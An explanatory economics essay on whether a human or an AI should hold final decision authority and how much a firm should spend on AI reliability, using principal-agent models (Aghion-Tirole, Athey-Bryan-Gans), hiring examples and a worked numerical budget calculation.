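# Who holds decision authority and how much to invest in AI reliability

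## Decision rights, AI reliability and what counts as underinvestment

When a firm brings an AI into a decision that its employees used to make alone, it must decide whether a person or the AI has the final say, and how much to spend on AI reliability, meaning how often the AI reaches the right answer. Economists tend to treat these two choices as one problem because people adjust to the machine they work with. An employee who can count on an accurate AI has less reason to check it, and a firm that foresees this may conclude that extra accuracy is worth less than it seems.

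Hiring illustrates the problem. When SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, 27% reported AI tools in recruiting, more than in any other part of their work. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications and uses an AI to sort them into those worth an interview and those not. The AI sorts 80% correctly, and a hiring manager may overrule it. A supplier offers a version that sorts 90% correctly, and the firm must decide how much the upgrade is worth.

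If nobody checks the AI, the upgrade cuts errors from 200 to 100, and the firm should pay up to the value of 100 better decisions. If a manager checks it, the upgrade's value depends on how many errors the manager catches. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a paper on paying people to check AI output, gives the probability that the final decision is right as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the probability that the AI errs and q is the probability that the human catches an error. If the manager catches half the errors, the old AI leaves 100 and the new one 50, so the upgrade is worth 50 better decisions. But if the manager knows the new AI is better, reads the files less closely and catches only a fifth of its errors, 80 get through and the gain shrinks to 20. If the manager stops reading altogether, 100 errors get through, the same as before the upgrade, and the firm gains only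 the time the manager saves.

What the firm gains from a small increase in reliability, after the human has adjusted, is the marginal value of reliability. Write V for the value of the decisions to the firm, E for the AI's reliability and e for human effort:

dV/dE = ∂V/∂E + (∂V/∂e) × (de/dE)

The first term is the direct gain with human effort held constant, which was 50 decisions in the example. The second is effort crowd-out, the loss from the human putting in less effort, which was 30 decisions.

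The formula for the manager's catches assumes that the manager never overrides a correct recommendation, but real managers do. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied the introduction of job tests at 15 firms employing low-skilled service workers, and found that managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendation ended up with worse hires on average. Where this happens, having the manager intervene less may improve results, and the crowd-out term can even become positive. Many firms can't tell whether this applies to them, since 56% of the professionals in the SHRM survey said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

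### Formal and real authority

Economists call the firm in this example the principal. It owns the outcome, assigns the right to decide and pays for the AI. The hiring manager is the human agent. The firm can see which applicants got interviews, but not how carefully the manager read the files. This hidden effort makes the problem hard, because the firm could require effort if it could observe it.

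*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard account of who decides in such a relationship, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first, some bad enough that neither would pick blindly. The subordinate can work to learn what the projects are worth, succeeding with probability e at a personal cost g(e) that rises increasingly steeply. The boss independently learns the same thing with probability E. Their interests partly overlap. The boss gets B from the boss's own favourite project and αB from the subordinate's favourite, while the subordinate gets b from the subordinate's own favourite and βb from the boss's. The closer α and β are to one, the more closely their interests align.

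Suppose the boss holds formal authority. A boss who has learned the payoffs picks the project the boss prefers. A boss who has not will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since the alternative is to guess or do nothing. The subordinate then has real authority with no formal right to it. So the subordinate's homework pays off only when the boss has failed to learn anything, which happens with probability 1 − E, and the subordinate works up to the point where

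(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

that is, where the expected benefit of a little more effort equals its cost. Put in b = 1 and the simple cost g(e) = e²/2, and effort comes out at 1 − E. A boss who is informed 20% of the time gets effort of 0.8 from the subordinate, and one who is informed 60% of the time gets 0.4. A boss who may intervene, and knows enough to do it, weakens the subordinate's reason to find anything out.

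Handing over the right to decide restores some of that effort. An informed subordinate now always gets their preferred project and falls back on the boss's choice only after learning nothing, so the condition becomes (1 − βE) × b = g′(e). With β at one half and a boss informed 60% of the time, effort rises from 0.4 to 0.7. But the boss loses control, and receives αB instead of B when both have learned the payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a principal can sometimes do better by staying uninformed, because ignorance makes a promise not to intervene believable.

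Much of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the subordinate is searching for something nobody yet knows. Aghion and Tirole note that closer monitoring improves behavior when the wrong action is clear in advance, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. A hiring manager's job involves both kinds of task. Spotting what the AI missed in a CV is search, but a firm can check whether the manager opened the CV at all. The second assumption, made in the basic model, is that the subordinate draws a fixed wage and does not respond to bonuses, so the boss cannot get more effort by paying more.

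In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the informed boss with an AI, so E becomes the reliability of a machine that learns for the principal without requiring effort. Under human authority, the human makes the final decision and may overrule the AI. Under AI authority, the AI's choice stands whenever it has one, and the human decides only when it does not.

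An organisation chart doesn't reliably show which of these a firm has. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. Yet one "almost blindly" advanced candidates whom an AI agent had approved, and another saw no need to double-check the candidates her tool filtered out. AI tools also wrote interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised interviews for hiring managers who rarely went back to the transcripts. The researchers found most of these volunteers by approaching 560 people on LinkedIn, so the interviews show how control can shift to AI tools but not how often it does. The mechanism is still the one in the 1997 model. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI decision support, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the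 trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a bad form of oversight in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They argue that a person can intervene only with enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. The danger for the spending decision is that a firm may buy an AI of modest accuracy because it expects a manager to catch the errors, when in practice the manager approves whatever comes through.

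### Reliability, bias and confidence

Reliability here is a frequency, and it is easy to confuse with bias, which is a systematic pattern in the errors. Two screening tools that each get 90% of applications right are equally reliable, even if one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes most of them on people who took time out to raise children. Athey and colleagues give the two properties separate symbols. E is the chance that the AI learns what the options are worth, and µ is the chance that, having learned it, the AI recommends the option the principal prefers. A firm can spend money on improving either one.

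The other property is calibrated confidence. An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration alone may not help much. An AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% on every application is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a firm decide which applications a manager should read. A second AI with the same overall accuracy might report 95% on half the applications and 65% on the rest, and be right at those rates. The firm would then know which applications most need the manager's time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "discrimination" for this ability to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones.

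They also use "reliability" more broadly than the economists do, to cover consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the task, predictability of failure and limits on how severe failures get. They treat accuracy separately. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability as they define it. Spending that improves accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to predict.

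### Four benchmarks for underinvestment

A firm underinvests in reliability only relative to some standard for how much it should spend. Writers on the subject use at least four standards, often without saying which.

- The technical limit is the highest reliability that anyone can currently build. A firm that stops short of it because the last few points cost more than they are worth to anyone misses the limit and can still meet the social level defined below.
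- The fixed-effort level is what the principal would choose if human effort did not respond to the AI. A firm that holds back because a better AI would make its managers careless misses this level, yet may be at the social level if careless managers would also wrong applicants.
- The AI-authority level is what the principal would choose if the AI had the final say. A firm whose managers catch most errors however good the AI is will buy less accuracy than it would for an AI whose choice stood, and so misses this level while meeting the fixed-effort one.
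- The social level is the reliability that is best once harm to outsiders counts, which in hiring means chiefly harm to applicants. A firm can meet its own fixed-effort level and miss this one, because a good candidate wrongly turned away bears a loss that never reaches the firm's accounts.

The fixed-effort level depends on which level of effort is held fixed. In the opening example, the upgrade was worth 50 decisions if the manager always catches half the errors, and 100 if the manager never catches any. Anyone who says a firm falls short of this standard has to specify the effort they hold constant.

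The social level of reliability need not be the highest of the levels a firm could sensibly choose. Society may want less reliability than the firm does if a more accurate AI makes the manager less attentive and the errors that then slip through fall mostly on outsiders. Much also depends on what counts as harm. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between hiring systems that differed in error rate, in who decides, and in safeguards such as a right of appeal. If applicants care who decides for its own sake, no spending on accuracy can remove that part of the harm to them.

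When Athey and colleagues write of holding back AI performance, they mean keeping it below the technical limit, in a model where extra reliability costs the firm nothing. Strikingly, holding back can still serve the firm's own interest, but the result does not show whether anyone else loses by it.

### Where the views part

The literature contains four positions. Athey and colleagues argue that a firm may do best with a less reliable AI than it could have, because a weaker AI keeps the human putting in effort. A second position is that an AI's manufacturer will spend less on reliability than is socially optimal when the user is liable for the AI's errors. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model such a manufacturer and a human user whose reliance on the AI's prediction may harm third parties. A third position, opposed to the first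 two, is that a firm that gives humans authority should choose the most reliable AI it can justify paying for, since a person who is free to ignore advice should decide better when the advice is better. Finally, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, favor selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones.

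These positions rest on different guesses about three factual questions. The first is how far human effort falls when the AI improves. If it falls only a little, there is little reason to hold reliability back. In Jabarian and Henkel (2026), *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment with 70,000 applicants, AI agents conducted some of the interviews and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, with no drop in the productivity of those hired, which suggests that people who make the final decision can make good use of an AI that gathers information well. But in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of randomly varied quality, or none, and found that those with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. How abruptly effort falls also matters.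 In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people keep up full effort until reliability crosses a threshold and then sharply reduce it, so a firm could make several harmless upgrades before making one that does serious harm.

A firm does not need to degrade its AI to keep managers vigilant if it can pay them for vigilance instead. But a better AI leaves a vigilant manager fewer errors to correct. A manager checking 100 decisions can correct at most 20 of them when the AI is right 80% of the time, and only one when it is right 99% of the time. A bonus tied to correct decisions must therefore grow as errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all rises without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. This result does not cover firms that also base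 pay on something else, which may be possible.

The third is who pays for errors. If the law made the supplier or the firm bear the whole cost of a wrong rejection, it would count the applicant's loss when budgeting for reliability, and most of the gap between the private and the social level of investment would close. But the law usually makes each party pay for only part of the harm, its liability share, and an applicant who never learns the reason for a rejection is unlikely to claim even that.

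## The case for a less reliable AI that keeps the human working

The argument that a firm might prefer a worse AI, even when a better one is free, comes from a small change to an old model. In Aghion and Tirole's 1997 version, the boss also has to work to find anything out, and works less when the subordinate works more. Athey and colleagues replace the boss with an AI that succeeds with probability E, which everyone knows. E doesn't depend on what the human does, so only the human adjusts their effort.

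### The model

Suppose a hiring manager works with an AI to fill one post at a firm. The candidates look alike at first. One is the firm's favourite, one is the manager's, and some would be a disaster for both. The firm can also leave the post empty.

| Choice | Worth to the firm | Worth to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's favourite | B | βb |
| The manager's favourite | αB | b |
| A disastrous hire | a large loss | a large loss |
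| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Both α and β are above zero and at most one, so each side gets something from the other's favourite. The disasters are bad enough that neither side would pick a candidate without knowing its payoffs. As in the 1997 model, the manager learns the payoffs with probability e at a personal cost g(e), which rises so steeply near e = 1 that no manager would choose e = 1.

The firm first gives the final say to either the manager or the AI. The manager then decides how hard to work. The party without the final say reports verifiable findings to the other, which then picks a candidate or leaves the post empty.

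In this basic model, an AI that fails makes no recommendation; it never confidently recommends a bad candidate. E is therefore the share of cases in which the AI has an answer, and the manager works to find answers in the rest. Checking a screening tool for mistakes is a different job, and the results apply to it only if people reduce their effort in much the same way at both jobs.

Under human authority, a manager who has learned the payoffs picks their own favourite, and one who has not takes the AI's candidate if there is one:

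Firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Manager: eb + (1 − e)βEb − g(e)

Under AI authority, the AI's candidate gets the job whenever the AI has one, and the manager's favourite gets it only when the AI has drawn a blank:

Firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Manager: βEb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The manager works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. A manager with the final say gets b by succeeding, but would have got βb with probability E anyway, so success is worth b − βEb. Under AI authority, success is worth b in the cases where the AI has failed and nothing in the others. The two effort conditions are therefore the same as in the 1997 model:

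g′(e) = (1 − βE)b under human authority

g′(e) = (1 − E)b under AI authority

Since β is at most one, the manager works at least as hard with the final say as without it. If β equals one, effort is the same either way, because a manager who likes the AI's candidate as much as their own has no reason to work harder to avoid it.

The manager's effort falls as E rises in both regimes. A manager with the final say works less because a better AI is a better fallback, and this effect is stronger the closer β is to one. A manager without the final say works less because a better AI more often makes their findings irrelevant.

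The firm must weigh the extra effort against the loss of control. If E is at least α, AI authority always wins, since a manager who never failed would bring the firm αB and the AI alone brings EB. If E is below α, AI authority wins when

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ (effort under human authority)/(effort under AI authority)

With the cost function g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), the ratio on the right is ((1 − βE)/(1 − E)) to the power 1/γ. When γ is high, effort barely responds to incentives, so the ratio is close to one and the firm gains little by putting the manager in charge. When γ = 1, which makes the cost e²/2, human authority is better only if α(2 − β) is above one and E is below (α(2 − β) − 1)/(α − β). With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, for instance, the manager should have the final say if the AI finds the answer less than 87.5% of the time.

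### What a better AI is worth to the firm

Differentiating the firm's payoffs with respect to E, and letting effort adjust, gives the marginal value of reliability:

AI authority: (1 − αe)B − (1 − E)αB × b/g″(e)

Human authority: (1 − e)B − (α − E)B × βb/g″(e)

The first term in each line is the direct gain. Under AI authority, when the AI succeeds where it used to fail, the firm gets B instead of the αB it would have got if the manager had found something. Under human authority, the AI's success matters only when the manager has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − e.

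The second term is the loss from effort crowd-out. The fractions b/g″(e) and βb/g″(e) measure how fast effort falls as E rises. Under AI authority, the firm loses αB from reduced effort when the AI finds nothing. Under human authority, it loses αB minus the EB that the AI brings in on average when the manager fails. If E is above α, that difference is negative and the firm gains when the manager works less, because the manager's effort mostly serves to get the manager's preferred option chosen.

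Athey and colleagues illustrate the result with the cost e²/2 and b = 1. The marginal values then come out at

AI authority: (1 − 2α(1 − E))B

Human authority: β(2E − α)B

With α = 0.9 as before, improving the AI under AI authority makes the firm worse off until E passes 44%, and E has to reach 89% before the firm does better than it would with no AI. Under human authority, the thresholds are 45% and 90%. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* similarly finds that, in its model, the loss of human effort can outweigh what the AI contributes when the AI is unreliable.

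These payoffs fall at first and then rise as the AI becomes more reliable, so the firm's best choice is always either no AI or the best one available. A mediocre AI can be worse than none, but in this example the firm never has a reason to choose a mediocre one. It would have a reason only if the manager's effort held up as reliability rose and then dropped sharply. Suppose a manager under AI authority finds an answer 90% of the time as long as the AI's reliability is no higher than 60%, and gives up beyond that point. With α = 0.9, an AI at 60% gives the firm 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is about 92% of B. Past 60%, the firm gets only what the AI finds, so it should stay at 60% unless it can get an AI that finds the answer more than about 92% of the time.

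Putting a human in charge can make AI reliability more or less valuable, depending on how often the AI already succeeds. In the abstract of the published article, Athey and colleagues write that a principal who wants effort is more likely to give the human authority and to reduce investment in AI reliability. Both choices follow from wanting effort, and neither need cause the other, though the abstract is easy to read as if human authority made reliability less valuable. In the quadratic example with β = 1, the marginal value of reliability is higher under AI authority than under human authority by (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. This difference is positive while the AI succeeds less than half the time and negative afterwards, so once the AI passes that point, a firm gains more from the next improvement if a human is in charge. Human authority shrinks the direct gain from reliability because the AI matters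 less often, but it can also shrink the crowd-out loss.

Some formulas in the January 2020 working paper differ from those above. It prints the effort ratio as ((1 − E)/(1 − βE)) to the power γ, which looks inverted, and concludes that AI authority is best when γ is not too high, but its own effort conditions imply that γ must not be too low. Its formula for the marginal value under human authority, (2E − α)B, holds only at β = 1. It also describes (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B as the benefit of AI authority over human authority, but this expression is the gap between marginal values. The gap in payoffs at β = 1 is (1 − α)E(1 − E)B, which is never negative. The paper's conclusion that a weak AI favors human authority still holds after these corrections if β < 1 and α(2 − β) > 1.

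### When the firm always wants a better AI

Proposition 1, the paper's main formal result, gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make the firm want the highest E it can get. One is that α is sufficiently low. The manager's favourite is then worth so little to the firm that lost effort hardly matters. The other concerns how effort responds:

g′(e) / (g″(e)(1 − e)) ≤ 1

where e is effort under AI authority. The condition is easier to understand in terms of failure rates. The AI fails with probability 1 − E and the manager with probability 1 − e. The condition requires that when the AI's failure rate falls by 1%, the manager's failure rate rises by no more than 1%.

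A more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off even when the firm and the manager want the same thing. If α = β = 1, they have the same favourite, and the firm gets B unless both the AI and the manager fail, which happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e). Suppose the AI's failure rate falls from 50% to 40%, and the manager responds by slackening so much that their own failure rate rises from 50% to 70%. Both now fail in 28% of cases, up from 25%, so the firm gets B less often.

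The manager allows this because the manager alone bears the burden of effort. A better AI lets the manager do less work for a similar result, so even a manager who fully shares the firm's goals gains from it when the firm loses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a separate model with a similar gap, in which the firm wants at least as much human effort on each project as the worker chooses to give. In that model the firm also pays to deploy the AI, so it can still want human work at a scale of AI where the worker would have stopped.

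How often the second condition fails depends on the cost of effort, which the theory barely restricts. If the marginal cost of effort is proportional to e/(1 − e), which satisfies all the model's assumptions, the condition holds at every level of effort and the firm always wants a better AI. With the quadratic cost, the condition holds whenever effort is at most one half.

The paper's illustration is unusually favorable to holding back. With b = 1 and no AI, the manager chooses e = 1 and never fails, although the model's general assumptions rule that out. Under human authority, an AI introduced next to a manager who never fails can only do damage at first. With b left free, the marginal value under human authority becomes

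(1 − b − αβb + 2βbE)B

which is positive from the start if b(1 + αβ) is below one. Cutting b from 1 to 0.5 is therefore enough to remove the case for holding back, at any level of α and β, and the same cut removes it under AI authority. So the proposition establishes that a better AI can hurt a firm, and leaves open whether this is common. The answer depends on how steeply real people cut their effort, which experiments have to measure.

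### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four types, based on who has the final say and whether the firm wants a better AI.

Replacement AI has the final say, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. A self-driving long-haul truck, the paper's example, could become one. A human driver may want to go too fast, or to route the truck through a friend's town for lunch. If the AI can handle almost any road, the firm gains by letting it decide, and the driver's remaining effort hardly matters. Getting the AI to that standard is the hard part. It may take repeated experiments to produce training data, because the firm's existing records may not be enough.

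Augmentation AI helps a human who keeps the final say, and the firm still wants it to be better. This approach suits cases where the AI is fairly weak, the staff want roughly what the firm wants, and their effort responds little to the AI's quality. *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI about the model, gives the example of systems that rank loan or job applications but don't make the lending or hiring decision. A firm may be more willing to train such an AI on records of past human decisions. The drawback, according to the article, is that human biases have more influence on the result.

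Unreliable AI has the final say, but the firm keeps it less reliable than it could be. Suppose a self-driving truck still needs a driver for unusual roadworks. If it needed the driver only once a month, the driver might stop watching the road, so the firm has the truck hand over control more often than necessary. The article describes a "sweet spot" in which the AI fails often enough to keep people alert. The article also describes people catching and correcting the AI's errors, whereas in the model they only step in when the AI has no answer.

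The paper recommends this type of AI where staff are poorly aligned with the firm, but Proposition 1 implies that if they are too poorly aligned, their effort is not worth protecting. In the quadratic example with b = 1, a better AI under AI authority can hurt the firm only if α is above one half.

The remaining type, antagonistic AI, leaves the human in charge and gives them a reason to dislike the AI's suggestions.

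### The argument for deliberate bias

So far, an AI that finds an answer has always recommended the firm's favourite. Athey and colleagues now assume it does so only with probability µ. Otherwise it recommends a candidate worth ᾱB to the firm and β̄b to the manager. That candidate is worth no more to the firm than the manager's favourite is, and no more to the manager than the firm's favourite is. A lower µ means more bias.

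Under AI authority bias does nothing for effort. The manager's findings matter only when the AI has drawn a blank, and its bias plays no part in those cases. The firm simply gets worse candidates, so it has no reason to want bias. Under human authority the effort condition becomes

g′(e) = (1 − E(µβ + (1 − µ)β̄))b

and effort rises as µ falls. A manager who does no work has to accept the AI's candidate, and the worse that candidate is for the manager, the stronger the reason to do the work.

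With the quadratic cost, introducing a little bias pays if

(β − β̄)b(α − E) > (1 − (1 − βE)b)(1 − ᾱ)

The left side is the gain from extra effort, which grows with how much the biased recommendation hurts the manager. The right side is the firm's loss from a worse fallback, multiplied by the probability that the manager fails and the firm needs the fallback.

Suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 0.9, and the AI finds an answer 30% of the time. With no AI, the firm gets 81% of B. With an unbiased AI, the manager works less and the firm's payoff drops to about 76%. If the AI instead always recommends candidates who are worth 80% of B to the firm and next to nothing to the manager, the manager works as hard as with no AI. The firm also has a fallback when the manager fails, so its payoff rises to about 83%. To use this effect, a firm would need to know which outcomes its staff dislike, and the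 paper suggests that data identifying them could be valuable for training.

The calculation omits at least one cost. In the model, the manager never quits, whatever the AI recommends. Aghion and Tirole show in their 1997 model that staff who care about a decision will accept a lower wage, or give up control of something else, in return for the right to make it. Staff who have to work to escape a machine's bad suggestions would presumably want extra pay, which the firm would have to subtract from its gain.

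In the Stanford HAI article, Athey gives a hiring example with a different outcome. If managers prefer to hire people who look like them, an AI trained on their decisions will learn the same preference, and the managers will be content with it. A firm that wants to remove the bias may have to gather new data, for example by adding candidates from historically Black colleges and universities whom it might not have considered before. The unbiased AI may antagonise the managers. If they still have the final say, they may read every application to make a case for the person they wanted all along.

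That extra effort works against the firm's goal. In the model's terms, α is low here, and a firm should not pay for effort that goes into a bad choice. The firm could instead let the AI overrule the managers, but Athey expects that to leave them unmotivated.

She generally advises that even when the AI decides better, "you might still want to let humans be in charge", because being in charge makes them pay attention. She presents the model as a way to think through how these choices interact. The model contains no estimate of the size of any effect.

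### Earlier arguments for knowing less

Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) had already shown that a principal can be too well informed. Easier access to information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives by making threats less credible. A boss might threaten to dismiss anyone whose results are poor. But a boss who can easily find out that a capable employee was merely unlucky will want to keep that employee, and employees who foresee this have less to fear from poor results. A boss who knows only the results is more likely to carry out the threat. The mechanism differs from the AI case, where the information is about the decision rather than the employee, but in both cases the principal gains from being unable to do something that would be tempting later.

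A firm that holds back its AI has trouble making that commitment believable. Once the manager has done the work, a better AI can no longer reduce the manager's effort and brings only its direct gain, so the firm would always like to switch to one at the last moment. A manager who expects the switch will work less in advance. Aghion and Tirole discuss the same difficulty with human bosses. In their model, a boss encourages initiative by taking on too many subordinates to supervise closely. The boss would rather promise to spend the time playing golf, but nobody would believe the promise, while an overloaded boss can't interfere. Likewise, a promise to leave a better model switched off is hard to believe, so a firm is more credible if it never bought one.

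*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) also examines an idea similar to the antagonistic AI. In its model, a decision maker relies on an adviser who can work to find evidence. Both want the same outcome, but they start with different opinions about the facts. An adviser who disagrees works harder for two reasons. The adviser expects the evidence to persuade the decision maker, and also wants to avoid turning up with none, because the decision maker will assume that the adviser hid something inconvenient. The drawback is that advisers who disagree do hide inconvenient evidence. When the disagreement is small, however, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible while the extra effort is not, so the decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

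This supports the idea that disagreement can substitute for pay, but differs on authority. Che and Kartik find that handing the decision to the adviser can reduce effort, because an adviser with the final say no longer needs to persuade anyone, whereas in the model of Athey and colleagues it never reduces effort. Which result applies to a firm depends on why its staff investigate. Recruiters who search through files to win an argument with the head office may search less once they can make the hire themselves.

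Che and Kartik also distinguish differences of opinion from differences in preferences. A slight difference in preferences need not benefit the decision maker, because it gives the adviser no reason to expect new evidence to favor the adviser's side. The conflict in the AI model is over preferences, so their result only partly supports that model.

### Effort that the firm can neither see nor reward

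The argument depends on the assumption that the firm cannot require effort or pay for it directly. If the firm could fix e in a contract, the crowd-out term would vanish, leaving only the direct gain, (1 − αe)B or (1 − e)B. That gain is never negative, so the firm would choose the most reliable AI available.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, draws on a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström. When a principal has to motivate an agent whose effort is hidden, more information about the agent never hurts the principal. Prat concludes that we should look for incentive-based reasons to withhold information from the principal in settings where something prevents the two sides from writing a full contract on what they can observe.

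Holmström's result applies to information about the agent, not to an AI's assessments of candidates. But a similar argument applies if the firm can make binding commitments. It could buy the best AI and commit to hiding the AI's answers in a random share of cases. The manager would face the same odds as with a weaker AI and would work just as hard, so apart from its price, the better AI could not leave the firm worse off.

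Athey and colleagues deliberately leave out pay to isolate the effect of decision rights. When Aghion and Tirole add a profit bonus to their own model, the best bonus is generally positive, but it falls to zero if α is small. A weakness of bonuses for good results when a manager works with an AI is that the manager also collects them when the AI did the work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* credits Bastani and Cachon (2025) with formalising the rising cost of such bonuses.

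But the model itself suggests a better bonus. The manager's report is verifiable, so the firm could pay an amount w for each verified finding, even when the AI already has the answer. The effort condition under AI authority would become

g′(e) = (1 − E)b + w

and the firm could keep effort at any level short of certainty by adjusting w, which never has to exceed g′(e) however good the AI gets. The bonus costs money, so a firm might still prefer a weaker AI if that were cheaper. It would then be holding reliability back to save on wages, which is a weaker claim than that a better AI is bad for the firm.

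The case for a less reliable AI is strongest where people cannot be paid for their effort. Che and Kartik note that government agencies can make only limited use of incentive pay, and they include judges among the experts whose performance cannot be rewarded through a contract. Athey and colleagues also mention judicial sentencing as a use of AI. A court that gives its judges a risk score can hardly offer them a bonus for each file they read before looking at the score.

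## A worked example: the best reliability budget under human and under AI authority

The analysis so far has treated extra reliability as free. In that case, with a quadratic cost of effort, a firm wants either the best AI available or none. Once reliability costs money, the firm may choose a level in between, which depends on who has the final say. The numbers below are an original calculation based on the payoffs of Athey and colleagues, who did not put a price on reliability. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates from any firm.

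### Payoffs and prices

Take the hiring manager again, with effort cost e²/2, and measure the firm's payoffs in units of B, the worth of its favourite candidate. A manager with no AI chooses e = b, so b is also the chance that the manager finds the answer alone. With an AI, effort is (1 − βE)b if the manager has the final say and (1 − E)b if the AI does. Putting these into the firm's payoffs gives

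AI authority: E + αb(1 − E)²

Human authority: αb + E(1 − b − αβb) + βbE²

and the marginal values of reliability are

AI authority: 1 − 2αb(1 − E)

Human authority: 1 − b(1 + αβ) + 2βbE

Let α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The manager's favourite is worth 90% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite. A manager working alone finds an answer half the time, which earns the firm 0.45 on average. The marginal values are 0.1 + 0.9E under AI authority and 0.275 + 0.5E under human authority.

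Suppose an AI of reliability E costs κE²/2. Each extra point of reliability costs more than the last, and a perfect AI costs κ/2, which at κ = 1.0 is half the value of the right hire. The firm buys reliability until the next point costs as much as it brings in, or until the AI is perfect. That gives E = 0.275/(κ − 0.5) under human authority and E = 0.1/(κ − 0.9) under AI authority. Once κ is low enough for the formula to reach 1, the firm buys a perfect AI. The table shows the chosen reliability and, in brackets, the firm's payoff after paying for the AI.

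| Cost of reliability, κ | Human authority | AI authority | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.39 (0.504) | 0.33 (0.467) | Human authority |
| 1.0 | 0.55 (0.526) | 1.00 (0.500) | Human authority |
| 0.9 | 0.69 (0.545) | 1.00 (0.550) | AI authority |

### Human authority can raise or lower the budget

With the manager in charge, the firm buys more reliability than with the AI in charge at κ = 1.2, but much less at κ = 1.0. The two budgets are equal, at 0.44, when κ is about 1.13.

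Without AI, the manager's effort is 0.5 under either arrangement. Under AI authority, adding a little reliability brings a direct gain at a rate of 0.55, but the manager's effort falls quickly and the firm loses 0.45, leaving a net gain of 0.10. Under human authority, the direct gain is slightly smaller, at 0.50, but the loss from reduced effort is only 0.225, because a manager who can still choose the candidate has more reason to keep looking. The net gain is therefore 0.275, so a weak AI is worth more to a firm that leaves the manager in charge.

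The comparison reverses as the AI improves. Under AI authority, the manager's effort falls towards zero, so the AI's answers face less competition from the manager's. Near E = 1, the firm uses every answer the AI finds, and there is almost no managerial effort left to lose. Under human authority, the manager still finds an answer a quarter of the time even when the AI is perfect, and in those cases the firm gets nothing from the AI.

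The AI-authority budget is also very sensitive to price. Its marginal value rises with E at a rate of 0.9, nearly as fast as the marginal cost, so a small change in κ changes the choice substantially. At κ = 1.05 the firm would buy 0.67, and at κ = 1.0 it would buy a perfect AI. Under human authority, lowering κ to 1.0 raises the choice only from 0.50 to 0.55. Predicting a firm's budget with this model would therefore require a much more precise estimate of the price of reliability if the AI has the final say than if a person does.

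### How much of the gap is restraint

At κ = 1.0, the firm does better with the manager in charge (0.526) than with the AI in charge (0.500). It buys reliability of 0.55 under the manager, compared with 1.00 under the AI. Because cost rises with the square of reliability, the difference in spending is larger: the firm spends 0.15 under the manager and would spend 0.50 under the AI.

Only 0.09 of the difference comes from the firm holding back to keep up its manager's effort. That effort is 0.3625 at this point. If it stayed there whatever AI the firm bought, the firm would choose 0.64 instead of 0.55. The other 0.36 of the difference arises because the manager finds the answer in 36% of cases, and in those cases the AI has nothing to add.

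The restraint also gains the firm little. A firm that did not account for crowd-out and bought 0.64 would end up with 0.524 instead of 0.526. With these inputs, the firm loses more by giving authority to the wrong party than by misjudging how its manager reacts to a slightly better AI.

The firm's 0.55 is 45 points below the AI-authority level and 9 points below the fixed-effort level. Neither shortfall is a mistake by the firm. The calculation leaves out the applicants' losses, so whether 0.55 is too little for them is a separate question.

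### The jump when authority passes to the AI

As reliability gets cheaper, the firm keeps the manager in charge and buys steadily more of it, until κ falls to about 0.92. At that point, human and AI authority both give the firm a payoff of 0.54. If κ falls any further, the firm hands authority to the AI and goes from buying reliability of 0.65 to buying perfect reliability. The firm's payoff barely changes at the switch, but its spending on reliability jumps from 0.20 to 0.46, and the manager, who had been finding the answer in a third of cases, stops looking.

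The best budget jumps from one that buys less than 87.5% reliability to one that buys more, because 87.5% is the threshold found earlier, for these values of α and β, at which authority should pass to the AI. A firm that planned to keep the manager in charge when the AI was more reliable than that would gain by giving the AI authority, and a firm that planned to put a less reliable AI in charge would gain by giving authority back to the manager.

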